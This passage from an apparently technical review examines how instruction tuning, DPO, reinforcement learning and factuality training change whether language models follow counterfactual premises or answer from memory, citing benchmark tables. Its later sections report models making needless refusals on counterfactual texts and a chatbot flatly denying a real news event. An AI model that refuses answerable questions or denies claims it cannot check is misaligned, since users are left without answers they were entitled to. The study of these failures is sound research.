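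The benefit shrank as the prompt included more retrieved passages, up to 20. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that strongly tends to follow supplied text is also more easily distracted by irrelevant text.

### What a model loses when no text is supplied

When the prompt contained no supporting text, the version trained with text did worse than the version trained without it. It was better at reading evidence but less able or less likely to answer from memory. General language ability was unaffected. Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 on seven common benchmarks after training with text and 68.2 after training without it.

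To examine this trade-off, the researchers built a false version of the training data. They used GPT-4o to write a plausible wrong answer to each question and a short Wikipedia-style passage supporting it. They then trained four models, one for each combination of true or false answers with or without the matching text.

The model trained on false answers without the text forgot more of its original knowledge and memorised more of the falsehoods than the model trained with the text in the prompt. This makes sense because a model that can read "the capital is Lyon" in the prompt doesn't need to change its stored knowledge to produce that answer. Without the text, it can only get the example right by changing its weights.

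This result is relevant to the transformers of Yamin and colleagues, which seemed to lose stored facts during counterfactual fine-tuning. Their prompts stated the false premise, so the models should have had some of the same protection. However, the questions also required a second stored fact, and the models were tiny, so the two experiments are hard to compare directly.

Lee and colleagues normally trained the model to predict only the response. When they also trained it to predict the supporting text, Llama 3.1's score on conflicting questions fell from 72.3 to 47.0, below the 60.7 it reached after training without supporting text. Their explanation is that predicting a text encourages the model to store its contents, while predicting only the response teaches it to use the text. Models trained on identical documents could therefore behave very differently in a knowledge conflict.

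Training on a mix of the two kinds of example gave a compromise, and an equal split worked best overall. Two separate models did slightly better, averaging 56.7 on nine datasets compared with 55.6 for a mixed model. The choice between them depended on whether the prompt contained a text. A rule like this would not help much with the Paris question, which needs both the prompt and memory.

### Can supporting text both help and harm?

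Lee and colleagues found that after training with texts, models more often follow texts that conflict with what they already know, even if the training texts agreed with that knowledge. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in context reliance to training texts that agree with what the model already knows. These results seem contradictory because they come from different comparisons.

Lee and colleagues compared two models at the end of training, one trained with supporting texts and one without. They did not test the base models or track scores during training. The model trained with texts could have reached 85 on the conflicting questions, dropped to 72.3, and still finished above the other model. Training on texts that repeat known facts could therefore be better than training without texts but worse than training on texts the model needs.

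The examples may also have contained more new information than the description suggests. Their responses are often several sentences long, with a relevant text placed before each sentence it supports. A model might know the main fact but not the details, and so still need the text to predict much of the response.

Goyal and colleagues saw context awareness fall even when the training data included external text. It fell after training only on the Alpaca examples that included an input, and after training on SQuAD, where every example has a passage. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues describe the training data in the earlier studies of lost context awareness as having no external text. That description is wrong for these runs, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the studies.

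### An effect that needs no raters

In these controlled runs, changing which training examples included a text, or which ones required it, was enough to change how the models handled conflicting information, without any reward for factual accuracy.

Human or AI feedback could still have influenced the models indirectly through the example responses. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the responses in Alpaca, and ChatGPT wrote the conversations in UltraChat. Both had been trained on human feedback, so a model that imitates their answers might also learn some of their tendencies. But this can't explain why use of the prompt fell after training on SQuAD, whose answers are short phrases copied from passages, with no hedging, refusals or corrections to imitate.

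Goyal and colleagues provide good evidence that example responses can reduce context reliance when they agree with what the model already knows. The claim by Yamin and colleagues that training rewards "consistency with memorized facts" therefore holds up fairly well for instruction tuning, but the mechanism differs from the one they propose. In the Einstein example, the text and the model's memory both give "violin", so training never penalises the model for following the text, but it doesn't require the model to use it either.

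## Preference-training and reinforcement-learning experiments

None of the instruction-tuning examples marked following the prompt as wrong. A preference pair can, because it contains a response to avoid as well as one to imitate. If the rejected response is the context answer, training directly lowers that answer's probability. This is the kind of pressure Yamin and colleagues refer to. Several experiments show how strong it can be, although most of them apply it in favor of the context answer.

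### One DPO update on the Paris question

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the usual RLHF objective. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, it is

loss = −log σ(*u*), where *u* = β [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to that copy, and σ is the logistic function.

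Suppose the prompt is the Paris question, and the model gives "Italy" a probability of 40% and "France" 60%. Before the first update, π and π₀ are equal, so *u* is 0 and σ(−*u*) is 0.5. The update raises the logit of the preferred answer and lowers the logit of the rejected one, each by βσ(−*u*) times the step size. With β = 0.5 and a step size of 1, each logit changes by 0.25.

| | "Italy" preferred | "France" preferred |
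|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "Italy" | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Change in the logit of "France" | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Context reliance before the update | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Context reliance after the update | 0.52 | 0.29 |

DPO trains a model towards whichever response is labelled as preferred, so it has no built-in tendency to favour memory or context. If both responses in a pair say "Italy" and differ only in tone, the pair has no direct effect on which country the model chooses. Most pairs in ordinary preference data seem to be like this, with raters choosing based on agreement, detail and directness.

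The first update is the same size however often the model already gives the preferred answer. It would still be 0.25 if the model said "Italy" once in a thousand attempts, because the developers supply the response. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward only answers that the model writes itself.

This calculation assumes that training can adjust the two logits separately. In a real network, an update on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts, and only an experiment can show how much its outputs on those prompts change.

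### Context-DPO

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make models follow the prompt. The researchers first built ConFiQA, a set of questions about passages that contain false facts. They had GPT-4 write true descriptions of well-known people, places and things, then replaced some of the names. The benchmark has 6,000 single-fact questions, 6,000 that chain two to four facts of which one is false, and 6,000 in which every fact in the chain is false.

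In one example passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question is who the head of state of Moore's country is. The preferred response contains reasoning from the passage that leads to Komšić, while the rejected one contains reasoning from the real facts that leads to Charles III. Such pairs compare an answer based on the context with one based on memory, a comparison missing from ordinary preference data.

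The table gives results for the single-fact questions. All four models had already gone through post-training. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses alone.

| Model | Context answers at start | After supervised tuning | After DPO | Memory answers at start | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
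| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

DPO has a large effect in every model. The failure of supervised tuning is harder to believe, since a model trained to imitate thousands of responses drawn from the passages should improve by more than a point or two. Bi and colleagues think that imitation doesn't teach a model to follow the context in general. The supervised run may also have involved too little training for a fair comparison.

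Gains were smaller when a question chained several facts. When one fact in the chain was false, training raised the share of Llama 2's answers that followed the passage from 45.4% to 54.3% and cut the share that came from memory from 26.8% to 11.3%. About a third of its answers after training therefore matched neither the passage nor its memory. The model had largely stopped answering from memory but often failed to infer what the passage implied.

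The training also improved accuracy on another task, MQuAKE, in which a prompt states one or more edited facts and asks a question that also depends on unedited facts. With one worked example in the prompt, DPO raised accuracy from 53.6% to 74.2% for Mistral and from 67.3% to 72.6% for Llama 2. MQuAKE is closer to the Paris question than ConFiQA is, because ConFiQA passages describe every link in the chain, whereas MQuAKE also requires the model to recall unedited facts without using the ones that the edits replace.

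Scores on TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage, changed by about two points at most. A model can evidently learn to follow false passages without becoming much less truthful on plain questions. A model might also be able to learn to answer plain questions truthfully without becoming worse at following premises, but this experiment didn't test that.

Bi and colleagues noticed that newer and larger models tended to follow the passages less. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the single-fact questions, far less often than Llama 2 7B. Bi and colleagues suspect that more refined training makes models more confident in their stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues would predict the trend, but the models also differ in size, pretraining data and other respects, and the comparison includes no base models.

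### Nine training runs from one model

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared several ways of further training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, including supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt (eight in this study), and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

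They measured context reliance on 1,089 facts that the starting model knew, using bare false sentences in the format of Pandere and colleagues' terse prompts.

| Training | Context reliance | Change from start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 0.569 | +0.011 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses evidence | 0.595 | +0.036 |
| GRPO, added reward for citations | 0.563 | +0.004 |
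| GRPO, added reward for making use of the text | 0.577 | +0.018 |
| GRPO, reward for the context answer in conflicts | 0.566 | +0.008 |
| Supervised, no conflicts | 0.583 | +0.025 |
| Supervised, mix of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant texts | 0.602 | +0.044 |
| Supervised, 78% conflicts | 0.620 | +0.062 |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 0.646 | +0.087 |

Supervised tuning without any conflicts also raised context reliance a little, so the difference between the run with 78% conflicts and the run with none is the fair measure of the conflicts' own effect. That difference averaged 0.044 over four random seeds.

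DPO worked far better on ConFiQA, the kind of question the models had trained on. Across five models from three families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, context reliance rose from between 0.36 and 0.59 to between 0.94 and 0.98, with gains of 0.36 to 0.60. The smallest model gained an average of only 0.09 on the bare false sentences, so most of what it learned was specific to passages like those in training.

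The DPO run used 4,500 pairs for three epochs, while the supervised runs used 1,500 examples for two, and the data differed as well. The results therefore don't prove that DPO is a better method than supervised tuning. Gupta and Gupta describe this as a comparison of complete training recipes.

The first GRPO run comes closest to the pressure that Yamin and colleagues describe, because it rewarded correct answers to real questions. The prompt included the supporting text. The model's score on those questions rose from 0.442 to 0.563, but its context reliance didn't fall, with an average change of +0.006 over four seeds. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the change was −0.002. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily make a model rely more on memory, at least over 200 training steps with the evidence supplied.

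More surprisingly, rewarding the context answer in conflicts made little difference. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all eight answers get the same score, and a separate check found that this happened for 61.3% of training prompts. The researchers first tried a short round of supervised training to make the model produce the context answer more often. Running GRPO afterwards added only 0.001, but the share of prompts with identical scores had barely changed.

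The scoring was crude because it only searched the model's text for the two answers. An AI judge agreed with it only moderately, and the judge was right more often on 100 outputs that one of the researchers labelled by hand, a sample that deliberately included many cases where the two disagreed. The judge still found a clear rise in context answers on ConFiQA after DPO, from 46% to 70%. The small differences among the other runs are supported only by the crude scoring.

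### Adding and subtracting a direction

Before training anything, Gupta and Gupta looked for a pattern in the starting model's internal activity that distinguished context answers from memory answers. At layer 21 of 28, the activity at the last token of the prompt is a long list of numbers, *h*. They averaged *h* over prompts that led to context answers, did the same for memory answers, and subtracted:

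*d* = average *h* before context answers − average *h* before memory answers

The result is a direction, *d*, in the space of possible activity. If the model uses this direction to choose between its sources, replacing *h* with *h* + α*d* while the model writes should make context answers more likely when α is positive and less likely when it is negative. The researchers compared each change with one of the same size in a random direction.

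These tests used ConFiQA questions that the model could answer without the passage. The starting model gave the context answer to 46.7% of them and the DPO model to 75.9%. Adding the direction to the starting model, without any training, raised its share to 56.9%, a gain 35% as large as DPO's. A larger α achieved 40% of DPO's gain but changed the model's other predictions by more than the researchers' preset limit.

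Subtracting the direction from trained models greatly reduced their context answers. The DPO model's fell to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% after subtracting a random direction. For the model trained on 78% conflicts, they fell to 26.7%, compared with 67.2% for a random direction.

Both models ended up below the starting model's 46.7%, so subtracting the direction removed more than training had added. It also made the DPO model give more answers that matched both sources or neither, 41% compared with 27% when a random direction was subtracted. The trained models evidently depend on this direction, as the starting model does, but the test can't show that training worked only by strengthening it. Adding the direction gives better evidence that training reuses it, but leaves about two thirds of the DPO gain unexplained.

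Other measurements also suggest that training reuses the model's existing mechanism for choosing between prompt and memory. The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most for this choice. In each trained model examined, seven or eight of these were the same as in the starting model, whereas a plain recall task shared none of them. This agrees with what Pandere and colleagues found after post-training as a whole. Training seems to change the strength of the mechanism, and nothing about such a mechanism inherently favours the prompt or memory. None of the nine runs used the ConFiQA pairs with the labels reversed, which would show whether preference training can reduce reliance on context as easily as increase it.

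### Ordinary preference data

Developers rarely train on pairs like those in ConFiQA. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed models through supervised tuning and DPO on general-purpose data and tested them on passages with false facts, mainly to learn which passages a model follows.

During supervised tuning, all the models became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO undid this in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened the bias toward similar wording in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on different preference pairs. Preferred responses overlapped with the question more than rejected ones did in the 8B model's pairs, and by a wider margin than in the 1B model's. This fits the DPO formula, but two preference datasets are too few to establish the cause.

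The study also suggests that ordinary preference training does not greatly reduce context reliance. On two tests with false passages, Llama-3.2-1B gave the passage's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout both stages. A drop like those in some released models would have been visible. But this result comes from one very small model, and the passages were mostly fluent texts, which models tend to follow anyway.

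### Reinforcement learning with a known prior

Nobody knows exactly how strong a released model's prior belief in a fact is. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by training small models from scratch on 9 million text games and comparing each model before and after reinforcement learning.

In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a changed world the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key could therefore mean bad luck or a changed rule. If a share *v* of chests has changed, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures is

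*v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) × 0.2^*k*)

For *v* = 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if the probability is above about 44%. A player that followed these probabilities produced the training games, so the researchers knew both the prior and the best move at each point.

They then applied GRPO with a reward for leaving the room in time. The table gives the model's probability of choosing the hammer over the key.

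| Situation | Calculated probability of a changed rule | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes 5% of the time, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Rule changes 5% of the time, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Rule changes 30% of the time, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning made the model stick with the key more often where that was the better choice and switch more often elsewhere, even though most rewarded games ended with the key.

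This changed when the training games rarely showed a timely switch. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. The probability those models gave the hammer, already small, fell by between a quarter and a half because training kept rewarding the key.

The number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won was a good predictor of whether a run learned to switch. If *q* is the chance that a single attempt uses the hammer and wins, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Adding up these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and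 a 90% chance when it was about 80.

This explains why large groups did badly with the same total number of attempts. Dividing 102,400 attempts into groups of 256 leaves only 400 problems. If 5% of chests have changed, about 20 of those problems reward the hammer, so the run can't reach 35 such problems however large its groups are. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned to switch, but all 10 did when the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each.

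Before reinforcement learning, the models responded less to each failure of a rule that had appeared in only 900 games than to each failure of a rule that had appeared in far more. Earlier work had suggested the opposite, that models hold on more firmly to rules they have seen more often. A likely reason is that the frequent rules also came with more examples of the key failing and the player switching. Pretraining text contains few comparable examples for ordinary facts, such as Paris being in France, so the result may not apply to them.

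A smaller test on OLMo-3-7B, a real pretrained model, showed the expected pattern. After one failure, the final post-trained model switched 95% of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74% of the time for rules with a strong one. Post-training made the model switch more often after a failure. The researchers couldn't run reinforcement learning on the model because it didn't play whole games reliably enough.

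The comparison is loose, because a failed key is evidence about the world, while the premise of the Paris question is an assumption the user has asked the model to make. Still, it suggests how feedback could weaken premise-following even if nobody dislikes hypotheticals. If nearly all training questions lack a counterfactual premise, the reward keeps favouring recall, and a model that seldom reasons from a premise gets too few successes to learn from.

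### Training for factual accuracy

The training closest to what Yamin and colleagues describe deliberately rewards factual accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama models write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. A program split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred response for DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

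The researchers also tried scoring claims without Wikipedia. For each claim, a model answered a matching question 20 times, and the score was the share of answers that gave the most common response. A claim scores well if the model repeats it consistently, whether or not it is true, so this reward is very close to "consistency with memorized facts".

Both versions reduced errors. For Llama 2, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 70% after supervised tuning to 90% with the Wikipedia scores and 85% with the confidence scores. The training and test prompts were plain requests such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft." Tian and colleagues tested no prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, so their results don't show how much it relied on context before or after this training.

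*FLAME* (2024) used a similar method in one of its experiments. A pretrained model wrote ten biographies of each person, and whenever two of them had different factual scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred response. These pairs again compare more and less accurate accounts of real people, with no premise for the model to accept or reject.

Later work has made the reward more precise. *Mask-DPO* (2025) starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and uses a separate model to judge the accuracy of its answers in detail. The paper's main measurements count correct facts, so they don't measure whether the model would set a fact aside when asked.

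*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the clearest example of the reward that Yamin and colleagues have in mind, one that favours memorised facts and discourages departures from them. Its method rewards the model for stating facts that are probable under its base version and penalises claims outside the base version's knowledge. A second reward model, trained with Wikipedia, corrects some of the base version's errors. The method works only on questions without supplied text, so it can't show how such a reward affects the use of a premise.

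*MedAgent-R1* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning affected a model's use of retrieved evidence. Rewarding only correct medical answers made the model more accurate but less faithful to the evidence, with its faithfulness score falling from 65.1 to 58.7. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text reduced this model's accuracy by 5 points, compared with 17 points for a model that was also rewarded for faithfulness.

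This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers can increase reliance on memory. It differs from Gupta and Gupta's GRPO result, perhaps because a model can recall more of the medical answers from memory. That would fit Goyal and colleagues' account, in which training reduces a model's use of text it doesn't need. But a model that sensibly ignores irrelevant text might still follow relevant text that contradicts its memory, so *MedAgent-R1* doesn't establish how the model would treat a counterfactual premise.

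The nearest measurement on counterfactual prompts involves no training. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested methods that make a model more factual by adjusting its internal activity or its choice of words. They also used MQuAKE. In one example, the prompt states that Stan Lee created a wrestling programme and that German is the official language of the United States. The question is then what the official language is in the country where the programme creator's spouse is a citizen. To answer, the model has to accept both edits and recall whom Stan Lee married.

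| Method on Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA, one best answer | Accuracy on edited facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 64.9% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 32.7% |

TruthX improved truthfulness most and reduced the use of edited facts most, which would fit if confidence in stored facts were the cause. The results for ITI and DoLa fit that explanation less well. ITI lost almost 14 points on the edited facts without any gain on this measure of truthfulness, and DoLa lost about as much while its truthfulness score fell. Intervening in a model while it generates text may simply make it worse at questions with several steps. Even if confidence in stored facts explains the TruthX result, changing a model's weights with factual preferences could have a different effect.

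### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train a model for factual accuracy and compare its use of explicit suppositions before and after. This is the central causal test of the claim, and the method of Tian and colleagues would make it fairly cheap. Four copies of the same model could train on the same questions, with equal numbers of pairs and steps:

| Preferred response in each pair | Purpose |
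|---|---|
| The one that Wikipedia supports better | Rewards truth |
| The one the model is more confident about | Rewards memorised facts |
| One chosen at random | Controls for the effect of further training |
| The better-supported one, plus suppositions where the context answer wins | Tests whether a few examples prevent any harm |

None of the first three copies should see a supposition in training. The starting model and all four copies would then answer the same few hundred suppositions about facts that the starting model knows. If *R* is the share of suppositions that a copy answers correctly from the premise, the effect of rewarding truth is

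*R*(truth) − *R*(random)

A negative value would support Yamin and colleagues, provided that answers from memory had increased. If refusals had increased instead, the feedback would have discouraged speculation without making the model rely more on its memory. A larger fall in the copy trained on its own confidence would suggest that memorised facts in particular were responsible, since that reward reinforces false beliefs as readily as true ones.

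The test questions should include some whose answer doesn't appear in the prompt, some with an irrelevant premise, and some that contain users' sincere mistakes about the same facts. A model that corrects the mistakes more often but still answers "Italy" to the Paris question has learned what most developers want. Each copy needs several random seeds, because many of the differences in the nine-run comparison were only a few hundredths. The fourth copy's suppositions must be about different facts from those in the test.

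## How deployed and recent models treat false or unfamiliar premises

Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their assistants, so tests of these assistants almost always cover only the finished product. Such tests can show which errors remain after training and which prompts produce them, but they can't separate the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning and feedback.

### One false sentence

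*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five post-trained models on 450 facts, mostly about films and other creative works. The simplest prompt includes a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and asks who directed it. In another version, the model's own answer is already in the conversation, and the user writes that a new source disagrees and supplies the false sentence. Two more versions, tested on 100 facts, each add an instruction, either to use only the document provided or to use the model's own knowledge instead.

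The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns appear to leave out replies that matched neither source.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
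| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

Four of the five models followed a lone false sentence at least 96% of the time. The post-trained models in the study by Pandere and colleagues followed terse statements far less often, but they were much smaller and had to continue a sentence rather than answer a question. This difference in format had a very large effect in tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, so it may explain much of the gap.

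Gaps in the models' knowledge explain part of the result, since they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document. But the commercial models also followed false statements on questions they had answered correctly. When a single message restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence, the model followed the sentence for 98.2% of the facts it had originally got right. Llama 4 Maverick did so for only 56.6%. Rejecting the false sentence was sometimes reasonable, because the false answers were chosen at random and could be impossible, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

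Most models switched to the false answer less often when their own answer was already in the conversation, especially on well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best-known ones. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.) DeepSeek's switching rate fell the most, but about a quarter of its replies matched neither answer, so it kept its own answer in only about 21%.

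Jeripity Venkata interprets these drops as competition between the document and stored knowledge. They might also occur because the model stays consistent with what it has already written, or because the words about a disagreeing source prompt it to check the claim. The single-message reminder lacked both the earlier turn and those words, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. Changing it took GPT-5.5 from always following the document to following it 6.1% of the time, with no change to the model's weights. "Use only the document" resembles an explicit supposition, because the user has said which source to answer from. Under that instruction, none of the five models seemed reluctant to repeat a falsehood. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored near 50% on Yamin and colleagues' questions with contradicting premises, which required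 an inference. Models may therefore have more trouble working out what follows from a counterfactual premise than accepting it, although the two experiments used different models and very different questions.

### When the task calls for memory

*Task Matters* varied the task more systematically. For each model, the researchers collected answers that stayed consistent across differently worded prompts, then wrote or selected passages that agreed or disagreed with them. For example, if a model answers that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

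Contradictions made little difference in the easiest task, where the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. In the other tasks, the model had to answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or report both views. Contradictions lowered the scores of all six models on these tasks, both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the five smaller open models.

GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on the passage-only task when the passage was implausible than when it was supportive, the largest such drop among the six models. On the memory-only task, it scored 89.2% with a supportive passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. A general preference for memorised facts would explain the errors on the passage-only task, but not those on the memory-only task, where the model relied on the passage when it should have used memory.

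The 33.7% seems hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's success at ignoring false sentences when told to use its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors, which probably helped. The two studies also used different kinds of fact. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, each supported by real text. A model that changed its answer had therefore failed to follow the instruction, but had not necessarily accepted a falsehood. In that study, making the instructions stronger or weaker changed the scores but not the ranking of the three types of passage.

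Repeating a plausible contradiction made models follow it more often when they were supposed to, without distracting them much on the memory task. Explaining why the passage disagreed with the model also made models rely more on the context, but hurt their performance on the memory task more. However, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, found that models accepted evidence more readily when the prompt gave several paraphrases of it than when the prompt repeated it or added details.

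A smaller experiment in *Task Matters*, relevant to AI feedback, had GPT-4o judge whether 50 answers matched a reference answer. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotator less (0.79) than the humans agreed with each other (0.90), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". When a response repeated the passage, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was false and dangerous.

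In this case, an AI judge relied on its own knowledge over the text. But the toothache answer was harmful as well as false, so this case doesn't show that GPT-4o would also reject "Italy" as the answer to the Paris question.

### Real documents that correct a mistake

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested conflicts in which the document was right and the model was wrong. They asked chat models questions without any document, kept the questions the models got wrong, and then supplied a real document containing the right answer.

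Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B rarely repeated their own wrong answers when a document contradicted them. Across six datasets, they did so in between 0.1% and 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama 2 gave the document's answer 77.0% of the time, repeated its own 1.6% of the time, and gave a new wrong answer in the remaining 21.3% of cases. Misreading the document was therefore a much bigger source of error than keeping the original answer.

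These figures probably make updating look easier than it is for firmly learned facts. A model that wrongly names the disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 may only be guessing, whereas the capital of France appears many times in its training data. In Jeripity Venkata's conversations, newer models resisted changing well-known answers, which supports this interpretation.

Answers the models had learned in training still affected how they used documents. For example, one document names Coldplay as the headliner of the Super Bowl 50 halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest. A model that had originally answered Beyoncé could keep that answer because her name appears in the text. Llama 2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when that answer appeared in the document.

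Kortukov and colleagues then added the model's stored answer to the prompt, after the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions from Google users, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5%. Part of the increase may have nothing to do with memory, since the model might pick any name of the right type that appears in the prompt. Adding a different wrong name would show how much of the effect depends on the model having stored the answer.

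### Long texts with false science

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models obey explicit instructions to follow a text, using facts that almost every model has learned. The counterfactual part of the benchmark has about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each question, a language model wrote a text of several paragraphs with invented evidence for a wrong option. In one text, researchers have found iron-like compounds in wood, and the question is why a tree branch floats on water. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the information provided, so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic.

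The wood question has the same weakness as some of Yamin and colleagues' causal questions. Even if wood were magnetic, that wouldn't explain why it floats, so a model that chooses "wood is buoyant" may have accepted the premise but rejected magnetism as the explanation.

Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models released up to September 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even leading models often failed to stay faithful to the texts across the benchmark's three parts, and larger models were not always better. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews the benchmark, singles out the counterfactual part as one where models often fall back on common knowledge. Scores for newer models are hard to find, partly because developers don't always run this part. *Thomson* (2026), for example, covers only the questions about missing and inconsistent information, which it considers relevant to legal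 work.

A newer benchmark, from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how recent open models handle similar texts. The paper tested 39 models on questions that each came with two texts, only one of which contained the answer. A model passes if it answers correctly from the text that contains the answer and says it doesn't know when given the other. One part of the benchmark uses original texts and another uses counterfactual ones. In the table, a needless refusal means the model declined to answer although the text contained the answer.

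| Model | Passed, original texts | Passed, counterfactual texts | Needless refusals, original | Needless refusals, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.7% | 34.8% | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 67.4% | 36.9% | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 48.4% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 69.8% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8% | 26.3% | 6.5% | 13.8% |

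Scores roughly halved when the texts were counterfactual, only partly because of refusals. Gemma 4 correctly chose when to answer and when to decline in 69.7% of the counterfactual pairs, but in about half of those it gave an answer the text didn't support. With original texts, this happened in only about 5% of all pairs. Many of the wrong answers presumably came from memory, although the scores don't distinguish them from misreadings.

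Needless refusals were more common with counterfactual texts in 38 of the 39 models. This could be because training discouraged speculation, or because the models detect that the text is wrong. OLMo 3 7B refused especially often, in 56.0% of counterfactual cases compared with 30.9% of original ones. Researchers could use its public checkpoints to find out when this behavior appears.

The two Qwen3.6 rows are the same model with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, it refused less often when the counterfactual text contained the answer, but it also answered 47.4% of the time when the text didn't, up from 21.5%, which lowered its overall score.

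### True news that came after training

On 3 January 2026, the United States announced that it had carried out a large strike on Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Shortly before 9 am Eastern time that day, WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the event. It also asked Perplexity, a search service built on language models. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied that there had been an invasion, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

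Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not. The event was only hours old, so no model could have learned about it in pretraining, and the chatbots that answered correctly must have had access to current information. The difference may therefore reflect when each product searches the web and how well it uses the results, rather than how readily each underlying model accepts new facts.

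A model without access to the news can't distinguish a real invasion from an invented one, and people do invent such stories, so rejecting an extraordinary claim isn't always a mistake. The mistake was to deny the event outright instead of explaining that it might have happened after the model's training data ended.

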